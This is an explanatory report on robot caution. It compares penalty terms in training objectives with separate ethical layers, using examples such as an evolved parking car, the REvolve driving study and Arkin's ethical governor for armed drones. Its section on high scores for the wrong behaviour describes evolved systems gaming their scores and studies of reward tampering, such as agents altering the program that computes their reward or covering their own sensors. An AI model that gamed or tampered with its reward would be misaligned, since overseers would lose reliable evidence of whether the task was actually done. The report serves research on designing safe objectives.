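# Separate ethical layers in robots, compared with caution written into the training objective

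## Two ways to make a robot cautious

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines should behave towards people and how to build machines that behave that way. In robotics much of the problem is physical, because a moving robot can run into someone. Engineers have two main ways to make a robot cautious. They can deduct points for harm during training and hope the robot learns to be careful. Or they can put separate software between the robot's decisions and its motors to check each action before the robot carries it out.

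### Controllers, training objectives and ethical layers

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into actions or proposals for actions. Programmers can write one by hand, but they often let an algorithm search for a good one, which requires a score that defines "good". An evolutionary algorithm tries out a population of controllers, keeps the better ones and fills the next generation with altered copies. The fitness function is the score that decides which controllers survive and reproduce. Reinforcement learning usually works on a single controller, which acts, receives a number from the reward function after each step and changes so as to collect a larger total. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the two scores are related. A reward scores one step, the rewards of a whole run add up to its return, and fitness is often the average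 return over several runs. The difference rarely matters for questions about caution, so this report uses "training objective" for both.

A penalty term is the part of a training objective that subtracts points for a harmful or risky event, such as a crash by a robot evolving to park. In its simplest form, which *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes for self-driving cars, the designer picks a negative number by hand and the car receives it whenever it collides. Some designers increase the penalty with the speed of impact. Either way, the penalty applies only when the car collides, so a drive that narrowly misses a cyclist scores the same as one that gives the cyclist plenty of room.

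An ethical layer is a module, separate from the controller, that evaluates the controller's proposed actions and can block them, replace them or choose among them. An ethical governor, such as the one Ronald Arkin's group designed for armed drones, checks a proposed action against explicit prohibitions and obligations. A consequence engine simulates each candidate action and ranks the actions by their predicted outcomes. Every layer needs an evaluation rule, the hand-written formula or logic that scores or rejects an outcome. A shield is a similar module used in research on learning agents. Engineers usually derive it from a formal specification, and it stops the learner from taking actions that would break that specification. To avoid putting people at risk, experimenters sometimes use a proxy human, a robot that stands in for the person.

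### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The usual philosophical terms for these designs come from James Moor of Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical-impact agents, which include any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design. His examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness and free will.

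A robot trained with a penalty term looks like an implicit agent, and one with an ethical layer looks explicit. People who build these layers roughly agree. Alan Winfield, whose group in Bristol built the consequence engine, wrote in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that a robot that only stops when someone walks in front of it is implicit. He called his own robot explicit because it models the consequences of its actions and applies rules to choose between them. He also conceded that hard-coded rules compel those choices and that the robot cannot justify them afterwards. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, count both governors and consequence engines as explicit.

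Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, disagree. On their reading, a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation. A vehicle with Arkin's governor is then an implicit agent, since the governor only removes options. So is a machine that receives a table of scored outcomes and computes the best one. A machine is explicit only if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. The more firmly a designer can prove that a layer works, the weaker the case for calling it explicit. They also argue that when an implicit agent does harm, a court can treat the harm as a product defect, as it would if a toaster electrocuted someone.

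Moor's texts leave room for both readings. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree", and he names neural networks and genetic algorithms as possible sources of ethical knowledge, so training alone does not make an agent implicit. These labels are probably less informative than whether the robot, when it acts, has a separate part that represents harm in a form a person can inspect and change. An ethical layer is such a part, but a controller trained with a penalty usually lacks one, because the penalty term is removed when training ends and only the behavior it produced remains.

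### A price and a limit

The two designs have a compact formal statement. Write V(a) for the task value of an action a, and H(a) for its expected harm. The penalty design chooses the action that

maximises V(a) − λ·H(a),

where λ (lambda) is a fixed number, zero or larger, that the designers choose. It sets how much task value one unit of harm costs, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) accordingly calls it a "price". The layer chooses the action that

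maximises V(a) among the actions with Ĥ(a) ≤ h,

where Ĥ(a) is the harm that the layer predicts and h is the limit.

Both lines are simplifications. Training scores whole patterns of behaviour over many runs, not single choices, and a governor may reject an action because it is prohibited, without computing any number. Either method can also use a penalty or a limit. The consequence engines that Dennis and Fisher describe add up weighted scores, so they apply a penalty inside a layer. A learning algorithm can take a limit as its target and adjust λ as it goes, raising it when average harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm falls below it. Researchers often fix λ in advance instead, because that leaves an ordinary learning problem which standard algorithms can solve. However, a good value is difficult to choose, according to *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

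### An invented example: the delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes or stand still. All the figures are invented. Harm is the probability of a collision, and the four columns on the right show the penalised score, V − λH.

| Option | Task value | Collision probability | λ = 20 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 0.05 | **9** | 5 | −40 | −490 |
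| Middle route | 8 | 0.01 | 7.8 | **7** | −2 | −92 |
| Slow route | 5 | 0.001 | 4.98 | 4.9 | **4** | −5 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With a λ of 20 the robot takes the fast route, with 100 the middle one and with 1,000 the slow one, while at 10,000 it never leaves the depot. A layer with a limit of 0.02 rules out the fast route, so the robot takes the most valuable option left, the middle route. It makes the same choice under a penalty with any λ between 50 and about 333, so an observer who saw only its choices could not tell which design it used.

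This agreement is common in fixed settings. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that for convex problems the right coefficient leads to the same choice as a limit. Convexity means, roughly, that each further cut in risk sacrifices more task value per unit than the cut before. The invented routes fit this pattern. Moving from fast to middle loses 2 points for a 0.04 reduction in risk, or 50 points per unit of risk. The rate rises to about 333 from middle to slow, and to 5,000 from slow to standing still.

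Finding the right λ is another matter, because the number means little by itself. Twenty points off for a collision and ten for a delivery may sound strict. Yet with λ at 20, a ten-point delivery beats standing still as long as the chance of a collision is below one half. Knox and colleagues ran this kind of check on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and seven of the nine functions they could evaluate gave the crash the higher score. They then worked out the crash rate at which each function would be indifferent between driving and staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.)

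The obvious fix is a much larger penalty, but it causes the problem in the table's last column. A learner that still drives badly incurs so many penalties that not moving becomes its best option, and it may get stuck there. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *CSPO* (2026) reports that penalties that apply only above a limit often need large or problem-specific coefficients, which can similarly make behaviour overly conservative.

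Limits also have weaknesses. A layer with a limit of 0.02 treats every risk below 0.02 alike, so it would choose a route worth 8.1 with a collision probability of 0.019 over the middle route. The penalty at λ = 100 would favour the middle route, which scores 7 against 6.2. Sometimes every option may break the limit, for instance when the robot is already in a cyclist's path and stopping is no safer than going on. The formula then gives no answer, so the designers need to have written another rule in advance. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for limits, accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold.

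### What happens when something changes

If the task value of the fast route rises from 10 to 30, perhaps because the parcel is urgent, then with λ = 100 the fast route scores 25 and the middle route still scores 7. The penalty design therefore accepts a collision probability of one in twenty, while the limit still forbids it. A controller that has finished training may go on as before until someone retrains it with the new values. Allowing more risk for urgent deliveries could be closer to what people want if the parcel holds blood for a transfusion, but probably not if it holds a late pizza.

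Retuning λ cannot restore the old choice, the middle route. The robot takes the fast route when λ is below about 510, takes the slow one from there to 5,000, and stands still above that. No value selects the middle route because the points lost per unit of risk removed no longer rise with each cut. The first cut loses 550 points per unit and the next loses 333. Ramirez and colleagues show that the same gap can occur in any non-convex problem, and deep learning problems are seldom convex. In their small classification test, without robots, they tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none reached the required level. A method that adjusted its coefficient during training reached it for 15 of 20 settings. They grant that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked. Their other objection is about accountability, and it may matter more in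 practice. Anyone can see that a limit has moved from 0.02 to 0.05, but lowering λ looks like routine tuning.

The layer has a different weak point, its predictor. If the predictor estimates the fast route's collision probability at 0.015 when it is really 0.05, the route falls below the limit of 0.02, and the layer selects it because it also has the highest task value. The layer has followed its rule exactly, but the robot is taking two and a half times the permitted risk.

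Training with a penalty needs no such forecast, as long as the collisions happen during training, because crashing in one run out of twenty lowers the score. But most designers would rather those crashes happened in simulation, and then the training depends on the simulator's predictions. If the simulated pedestrians avoid the robot too easily and the fast route crashes in only 1.5 per cent of runs, that route scores 8.5 against 7 for the alternative, even with a λ of 100 and the route's original value of 10.

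The designs also differ in timing, because a penalty counts harm after it happens, averaged over many runs, while a layer checks each action beforehand. A robot learning from a penalty on a real pavement would therefore have real collisions before it became cautious. Adjusting λ to meet a limit on harm does not remove the problem. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that learners trained this way often break the limit during training. A layer can guard the robot from its first day, but it has to reason while the robot is moving. Dennis and Fisher mention a later consequence engine that, for practical reasons, evaluated only some of the possible actions.

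### Three kinds of failure

A cautious robot may cause harm because of misspecification, a mismatch between what its designers want and what their objective or rule rewards or permits. Knox and colleagues describe a typical case in training, in which an agent drives in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal. Ethical layers are just as vulnerable to misspecification. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that the designer of a rule-based governor must decide beforehand which rules to include, and a limit on collisions does not stop a delivery robot from parking across a wheelchair ramp.

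Wrong prediction or perception is a separate fault, because even a rule that is exactly what everyone wanted can be applied to a false figure, like the 0.015 above. Dennis and Fisher quote Arkin's group as calling accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of its governor research, and the test scenarios supplied that information in advance.

Cautious behaviour may also fail to carry over to new conditions. A controller may be careful on the streets where it learned and careless on others, even with the same objective and working sensors. The way designers write penalties adds to the danger. Researchers described to Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward for eight driving papers. In every case they had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily, which may fit the reward only to the tested context. Imposing a limit in training does not solve the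 problem because, as Ramirez and colleagues note, a constraint that holds on the training data can fail on new data. An explicit rule keeps its wording when the robot moves to another town, but its predictor may not stay accurate there, and Nallur doubts that rules fixed in advance cope well with situations their designers never imagined.

These faults can occur together and look alike to a bystander, but an engineer can often separate them by giving the robot the true collision probabilities. If it still takes the wrong route, the objective or rule needs rewriting. If it now takes the right one, the fault was in the predictor or the sensors. A fault that appears only away from the training streets requires training and testing in more places, and a larger λ may not fix it.

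## A parking robot evolved with a penalty for crashing

Evolutionary robotics breeds robot controllers by a process modelled on natural selection, and its researchers often put caution into the fitness function. Wahby and Hamann tested increasingly large crash penalties on a small car learning to parallel park at the University of Paderborn in Germany, and reported the results in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success* (2015). They wanted to protect the car from damage, and they used no proxy humans. But a penalty for hitting things works the same way whether the car hits a block or a person's foot, so the results also matter for robots that move among people.

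### How evolution produces a controller

Most researchers in the field use the same cycle of testing, scoring, selecting and altering, according to Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*. For the simulated parking car it ran like this:

1. The algorithm creates 30 small neural networks with random settings. A neural network is a web of simple units that turns inputs into outputs, and the numerical weights on its connections determine how.
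2. One network takes control of the car at the starting position. Every 0.06 seconds it receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right. Its two outputs set the motor and choose one of seven steering angles.
3. The trial ends after 75 steps, or 4.5 seconds, or as soon as the car hits something. The fitness function then scores it.
4. Once all 30 networks have had a trial, the algorithm drops weaker ones and fills the next generation with altered copies of better ones. Most changes adjust the weights, some combine two parents, and a few add a unit or a connection.
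5. The new generation goes through the same trials, and the algorithm stops after 60 generations.

A crash lowers a network's score, which makes the network less likely to leave descendants, so later generations should contain fewer networks that drive into walls. Individual networks aren't shown how to park and don't learn from their own crashes, so any improvement depends on the fitness function, which computes the score. Nelson and colleagues call this function the heart of the method and add that it often limits how good the controllers can become.

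### What the score contains

The car's score starts from an error, E, which adds up everything the designers disliked about a trial:

E = Σ [P_align(t) + P_stop(t)] + w_f·S_f(T) + w_r·S_r(T) + w_b·S_b(T) + P_bal + P_crash

The sum runs over the time steps t, from the first to the last step, T. In the simulation the terms had these values:

- P_stop(t) is 0.2 for every step at which the motor is off.
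- P_align(t) applies whenever the car is more than 7 centimetres from whatever is on its right. It equals a tenth of that distance in metres.
- S_f(T), S_r(T) and S_b(T) are the distances in front, to the right and behind at the end of the trial. Each has a weight of 2.
- P_bal grows as the car ends up further from the middle of the slot.
- P_crash is the penalty for a collision. The car pays it once, because the trial ends there.

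The fitness is then

F = (E_max − E)²,

where E_max, the largest error the designers allowed for, is 6. A car with no error at all would score 36. P_crash plays the part of λ, the price of harm in the formula for the penalty design.

All the caution came from the designers, in the form of a crash penalty that was one of 15 numbers in their table of settings. They changed several of these numbers when the task changed. When the car had to drive into the slot forwards, they raised the crash penalty from 0.4 to 1 and doubled the weight on being centred. The formula also has no term for the parking slot. It gives a high score to a car with something close in front, behind and to its right, which assumes that these are good signs of having parked, as they were in this arena.

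### Fewer collisions and lower scores

Wahby and Hamann tried eight crash penalties in simulation: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 2 and 3. They ran the whole evolutionary process 50 times for each value. Each run contained 1,800 trials, for a total of 720,000 parking attempts and about 37.5 days of computing time.

Collisions fell as the penalty rose. Up to a penalty of 1, the decline was roughly linear and the best controllers still parked well, but there were more than 400 collisions per run, over a fifth of all trials. Penalties above 1 reduced collisions further but lowered the fitness of the best controllers in the last generation. Wahby and Hamann concluded that designers face a trade-off between protecting the robot and finding a good controller.

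The evidence for the second half of that trade-off is weaker than it looks, because the reported fitness includes the penalty. Suppose a car parks with an error of 1.5 and bumps the wall as it finishes. Its fitness is 4.5², or about 20, with no crash penalty, about 12 with a penalty of 1, and about 2 with a penalty of 3, even though the car drove the same way each time. A car that parks without a bump gets the same fitness at every penalty setting.

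The drop in fitness therefore shows worse parking only if the best controllers did not crash, and Wahby and Hamann do not say whether they did. The controllers' individual scores could partly settle this. At a penalty of 3, a car that crashes cannot score above 9 (as long as its error stays below 6), so any controller that scored above 9 at that setting must have parked without crashing. A better measure would leave out the penalty and compare, for example, how far each car ended up from the middle of the slot. The trade-off is still plausible, because a car can't park without approaching walls and a heavy penalty discourages that, but its size is unknown.

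The collision count does not have this problem, but it covers the whole run, including the first generations of random controllers, so it measures how much damage the car suffers during evolution. Wahby and Hamann do not report how often the finished controllers crash, which matters more for a robot about to leave the laboratory.

They also evolved controllers on a physical car built from Lego bricks, with four ultrasonic distance sensors and a Raspberry Pi computer. The car scored its own trials, and a person put it back at the start after each one. They ran each of three versions of the task ten times.

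| Task | Crash penalty | Trials per run | Average collisions per run | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long slot, reversing in | 0.4 | 150 | 81 | 54% |
| Short slot, reversing in | 0.4 | 150 | 88 | 59% |
| Short slot, driving in forwards | 1 | 300 | 144 | 48% |

The cars learned to park. In the hardest version, the best controller drove in forwards, turned towards the corner of the slot to make room and then reversed into place. Wahby and Hamann consider a collision rate of about one half to be good, given that evolution started from random controllers and they influenced the car's behaviour only through the fitness function. However, they never ran the real car without a penalty, so their results don't show how many collisions the penalty prevented. The penalty also had little time to work, because evolution ran for only five generations and they say the effect builds up over several.

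### When stopping costs more than crashing

A cautious driver stops when unsure, but a car in this simulation gets a much larger error for standing still throughout a trial than for crashing early. The calculation is this report's own, based on the simulation's published settings. A car that never moves adds 0.2 to its error on each of 75 steps, or 15 in total. A crash adds at most 3, even at the highest penalty tested, and ends the trial, so no error is added for the remaining steps.

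The objective penalises even a short pause heavily. Fifteen steps without the motor (0.9 seconds) carry the same penalty as a crash at the highest setting. The real car had a crash penalty of 0.4 in its two reversing tasks, so a pause of two steps (0.12 seconds) carried the same penalty as a collision. The objective also penalises keeping a distance. A simulated car that stays 40 centimetres from the wall on its right receives a penalty of 0.04 per step, which adds up to 3 over a full trial.

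Wahby and Hamann give no rule for errors larger than 6, and whether the fitness F has the same ordering depends on that rule. If the formula applies as written, standing still, with an error of 15, scores (6 − 15)², or 81, because squaring removes the minus sign. That beats perfect parking, which scores 36. Their program almost certainly treated large errors differently, such as by setting the fitness to zero. A random network can easily keep the motor off, so scores of 81 would have appeared early and spread through the population, but the chart of the best simulated controllers runs only from about 6 to 20. If large errors do count as zero, a crash with a total error below 6 scores better than never moving.

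Wahby and Hamann report no car that crashed to avoid the penalty for stopping. They had a sensible reason to penalize stopping, since a car that doesn't move is useless and they wanted the car to park in one continuous movement. The obstacles in their arena were also fixed blocks, so stopping protected nobody. But with the same settings in a car park, a car would lose more points for waiting a second for a child to pass than for hitting the child.

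### Why they chose a penalty over a protection layer

Wahby and Hamann considered two other ways to protect the car. One was to limit its acceleration so that collisions would be gentler, but that would rule out some efficient ways of parking. The other was a hardware protection layer, which has the same structure as an ethical layer but protects the robot. It monitors the motor commands and sensor readings, perhaps using a model of the surroundings, and stops the robot when a command looks too risky.

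They object that a layer can only react to what it senses, so it needs reliable sensors that cover the robot's surroundings well, which simple robots often lack. The four sensors on their own car each cover 15 degrees, a sixth of the full circle in total, and none points at the car's corners. They argue that a penalty depends less on the sensors because evolution favours controllers that stay away from walls in general, so the robot spends less time in places where a missed reading would matter. They admit that this helps less when the task requires the robot to get close to walls, as parking does.

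The argument has some force, but the penalty depends on sensors too. The real car computed its fitness from the same four sensors, which can greatly overestimate the distance to a smooth surface at a shallow angle. Wahby and Hamann say this happened fairly often, and they programmed the car to ignore any reading that jumped too far from the one before. A false reading probably does less harm to a fitness score, where it spoils one of many trials, than to an ethical layer, where it can cause an immediate crash. But the finished controller still steers by those sensors, with no second check.

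The penalty also did not protect the car in the first generation, when a separate layer could already have stopped it. The experiment did rely on one hand-written safeguard, which cut the motor whenever the real car hit something. Wahby and Hamann left a comparison between a penalty and a protection layer for future work, so they argue for their preference without measurements of the alternative.

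### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Designers of evolved robots have worried about collisions since the field began. Wahby and Hamann cite a 1994 experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a small wheeled robot. Its fitness function multiplied three terms, one for speed, one for driving straight and one for keeping clear of obstacles. Without the term for driving straight, a robot could score well by spinning fast on the spot, where it never hits anything. Because the terms are multiplied, the whole score drops to about zero if any one term does, as happens when the robot stands still or presses right up against a wall. When designers add the terms instead, as in the parking score, a robot can make up for a collision with points saved elsewhere.

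Closing one loophole often leaves others open. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which evolved systems earned high scores in ways their designers had not intended. In one, Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for moving forwards, hoping that they would walk, but he got tall, stiff bodies that fell over in the right direction. In a case directly about safety, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring aircraft to a safe stop on a carrier. The algorithm soon reached perfect scores by applying forces so large that they broke the simulator's physics.

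Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied these lessons to an imaginary office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. If the robot earns points for each mess it cleans, it may make new messes to clean. If it earns points for reaching a destination, it may knock over a vase on the way because doing so loses no points. Designers could add a penalty for every accident they can think of, but Lehman considers a complete list unrealistic. Even a correct penalty takes effect only after some robots have broken vases, just as the real parking car had 81 to 144 collisions per run. Later generations may still cause accidents, because a random change can make a careful controller careless.

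Lehman also writes that designers usually deal with an exploited score by patching the function and running it again once they notice the strange behaviour, sometimes only to meet a new exploit. These failures happen before the final experiment, so they rarely appear in print. Nelson and colleagues likewise suspect that most attempts that produced no working controller went unpublished. The lack of any reported exploit in the parking experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the score was sound. Lehman adds that researchers often test evolved robots in the same situation in which they evolved them. This was true of the parking car, which started each trial from a set position beside the slot, so the results are a poor guide to how careful it would be in another car park.

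A more drastic failure is reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its score. A robot might alter the program that computes its reward, or cover its own camera so that a dirty room looks clean. A robot that grades itself with its own sensors, as the Lego car did, could at least block those sensors, though a network with four inputs is unlikely to find such an elaborate strategy. Researchers have studied tampering in small simulated grid worlds, where an agent can visit certain squares to change how it earns points. NEAT, the algorithm that evolved the parking controllers, did badly there because it kept the highest-scoring agents, which were the ones that tampered. Algorithms that also favoured varied behaviour kept some agents that did the job as intended, alongside many that cheated. A person still had to check which were which, because the two kinds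 could not be distinguished by score.

### People as the fitness function

People may recognise good driving even if they cannot write a formula for it, so one way to deal with controllers that exploit their score is to let people do the scoring. Lehman discusses interactive evolution, in which a person chooses which controllers reproduce, but the work is monotonous and people tire of it. He also warns that quick human judgements can be fooled, for example by a cleaning robot that sweeps the mess under a rug.

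Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) tried a less tiring version in *REvolve*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They evolved reward functions instead of controllers. In each generation, the language model GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as short programs, and each one trained a separate car in a driving simulator. People then watched pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and picked the better driving. They also ticked boxes to show what they liked and what needed work. An Elo system, the method used to rank chess players, turned their choices into fitness scores. GPT-4 used the scores and feedback to change one part of a successful reward function or to combine parts of two.

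Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, a modest workload that came to 1,400 judgements over seven generations. The computing demand was greater, with one generation of driving taking about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Hazra and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only two random seeds (different random starting points).

A new group of evaluators then compared the best cars. A human driver came first with an Elo score of 1586, followed by the REvolve car with 1575. A version that replaced the human judges with a hand-written fitness function scored 1529, so the judges helped to produce driving that people like. A car trained on an expert's reward function scored 1397. By the Elo formula, evaluators would prefer the REvolve car to the human driver about 48 per cent of the time, and to the expert's car about 74 per cent of the time.

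It is less clear that they produced caution. The best driving reward that Hazra and colleagues publish subtracts 100 for a collision and 10 for driving slower than 4.5 metres per second (about 16 kilometres an hour). But its last line limits the total for any step to between −1 and 1, so both penalties become −1. A car that brakes almost to a halt for a pedestrian therefore loses as much on that step as one that hits the pedestrian.

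A crash does have a further cost, because it ends the drive. A car that drives well can earn up to 1 point per step, so it gives up a lot by crashing early in a drive of 1,000 steps. A car that can't yet drive has much less to lose. If it stands still for all 1,000 steps it collects −1,000, while an immediate crash costs it 1 point. This is the same problem as in the parking score, although here GPT-4 wrote the function and people had judged the results. Hazra and colleagues report no car that took advantage of it. (Their instructions to GPT-4 did say that the car must avoid staying inactive.)

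The same reward function ignores the distance to the car ahead. It rewards speed, smooth steering and staying near the middle of the road, so a near miss does not by itself lower the reward. The best function from the version without human judges does include a bonus for clear space in front. One pair of functions proves little about the two methods, but short clips are probably a poor way to teach caution. Evaluators could and did comment on collision avoidance, but a car that crashes once an hour would look safe in nearly every clip of 30 to 40 seconds.

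A test in heavier traffic showed the same measurement problem. Hazra and colleagues used their best reward function to train new cars from scratch in a simulation with several other cars manoeuvring. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps. The REvolve cars lasted 135 on average before a collision or speed violation ended the drive, compared with 71 for cars trained on the expert's reward. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the cars' vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming traffic, a fault that no reward function could fully fix. Yet on the hand-written fitness scale the REvolve cars scored 0.68 and the human driver 0.75, a small gap given how much earlier the cars' drives ended. The scale gives −1 for a collision but otherwise rewards the right speed and closeness to the planned path.

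## Arkin's ethical governor for armed drones

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built an ethical governor for a simulated armed drone. It checks every attack the drone's controller proposes and blocks any that would break the laws of war or the drone's orders. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe bounds. The ethical governor has the same structure as the protection layer that Wahby and Hamann later considered for their parking car but did not build.

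The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, which Arkin told Communications of the ACM was far less than any of his earlier defence grants. He wanted to find out whether autonomous weapons could eventually act more humanely than human soldiers. His group also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. Arkin reported in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) that 56 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to kill a person, and 59 per cent thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young Western man with a positive attitude towards robots, so the general public may be warier.

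### How the governor stops an attack

The governor sits between the controller and the actuators, the parts that move the drone and release its weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a "bolt-on component" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It needs only the controller's proposed action and information about the surroundings, so it can work with different kinds of controller.

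People write the governor's rules in advance as short records. Each record has a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a description in plain English, a switch that turns the rule on or off, and a logical formula that the software can evaluate. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and where troops may use force on a mission. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

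In the first published simulation, a patrolling drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery lies inside a zone where the drone's orders allow attacks, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements that a logic program can use, including "the target is identified", "the target is inside the zone" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".

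The governor then checks the prohibitions. One forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark, and the designers had classed cemeteries as landmarks. A single applicable prohibition is enough to block an attack, so the governor suppresses this one and the drone resumes its patrol. The governor also sends the reason to the drone's planning software, which can look for another course of action and inform the human commander.

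The rule protects the cemetery, so it covers the mourners only while they are there. If the same group had been walking along an open road, the prohibition would not have applied, and the safety of any civilians among them would have depended on the governor's later estimate of damage.

### Why an attack needs an obligation

If no prohibition applies, the governor looks for an obligation. Written as logic, it permits an attack only if

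I ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P,

where I means that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means that the expected damage is proportionate. (The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not".) One prohibition blocks the attack whatever the obligations are, and one obligation is enough if nothing blocks it.

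Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should kill only when its orders require it to. They reject a simpler governor that would allow any attack no rule forbids. Their main reason is accountability, because a required attack can be traced to an order that somebody wrote and somebody else accepted. The requirement also keeps a robot from attacking just because the people who wrote the prohibitions failed to imagine a situation, since Arkin's governor holds fire unless someone has ordered that kind of attack.

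The protection this adds depends on how narrowly people write the obligations. The obligation in the second simulation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", covers many situations.

The drone holds fire if it cannot identify its target with enough certainty, but missing information can still lead to an attack. The landmark rule takes effect only when the governor has evidence of a landmark, so a cemetery that was missing from the map and not recognised by the sensors would not have stopped the attack. Designers could reverse the rule and require proof that no protected site is nearby. The drone would then be safer when its map is incomplete, but it might rarely be able to attack.

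### The hospital, the apartment building and the taxi

In the second simulation, the drone finds an enemy convoy close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. The governor therefore checks proportionality, the legal principle that an attack must not cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage it brings.

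Every target has a score for military necessity, which measures how much its destruction matters to the mission. A table then sets the worst collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) that the governor will accept:

| Military necessity | Worst collateral damage accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The governor searches through different ways of carrying out the attack. It rejects any that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that no matter how great the military necessity. It also rejects any that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so much harm. Every remaining option could kill the people in the taxi, but the governor picks one with low expected casualties and permits the attack.

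The governor allows more harm for more important targets, whereas the delivery robot's limit is fixed. A penalty in the training objective makes a similar trade-off, but the governor's is written in a table that anyone can read. No level of military necessity can outweigh the prohibition that protects the hospital.

The governor's search for a means of attack does less to protect civilians than the principle behind it requires. Arkin's group adopted the principle of double intention from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Under this principle, soldiers must reduce harm to civilians as far as they can, as well as avoid harming them on purpose. But the governor begins with the most effective means of attack and tries a weaker one only if the first cannot satisfy the rules. Once it has found an acceptable option, it does not check whether a weaker one would have spared the taxi. The search also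 does not include waiting for the taxi to leave.

### What the simulations did not test

The simulations show that the logic works as its designers intended in two situations they chose. The controller attacked every enemy it identified, which made the governor's interventions easy to see. Arkin's group expected a deployed drone's controller to have some ethical limits too, but the simulations do not show how those limits would work together with the governor.

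The drone also identified its targets correctly in both scenarios, and neither scenario gave the governor an outdated map. The damage figures and the table were hypothetical. The scenarios produced no error rates, and no human soldiers faced the same decisions, so the results cannot support the hope that robots would be more humane than human soldiers.

The group did not compare the governor with a learned controller either. A drone trained with a large penalty for damaging cultural sites might also have held fire at the cemetery, at least if its training had included cemeteries. In that case, the governor's clear advantage would be that it could report which rule stopped the attack.

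### Simulated guilt

The governor acts before an attack, but some attacks turn out worse than it predicted. Arkin's group built a second module, the ethical adaptor, for these cases. It keeps a running score that they call "guilt", though they stress that the word refers to a number and that the robot feels nothing.

After each attack the drone compares the observed damage with the governor's forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds

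guilt = a(β − θ)

to the score. Here β is a weighted sum of the harms, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. Criticism from a human operator can also raise the score. Each class of weapon has its own cut-off, with the lowest for the most destructive, and the drone loses the use of a class once the score passes its cut-off. At the maximum score it loses all its weapons, though it can still carry out tasks such as reconnaissance.

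Arkin and colleagues work through an example in which the drone expected no civilian harm, but the attack killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. Each death has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justified add 50, and excessive damage to buildings adds 25. With a at 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, and no threshold subtracted, the score is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75.

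That was enough to disable the most destructive weapons. A second attack that went worse than forecast raised the score to its maximum of 100 and disabled the remaining weapons until an operator overrode the adaptor or people reviewed the mission.

The designers say they chose these weights arbitrarily, but the structure matters more than the numbers. The two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest came from exceeding the permitted damage. The same attack would have added 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on a very important one. The drone's self-assessment responds only to damage beyond the forecast, so if the governor had predicted the deaths of the taxi passengers, the drone would continue with its score unchanged unless a person criticised it.

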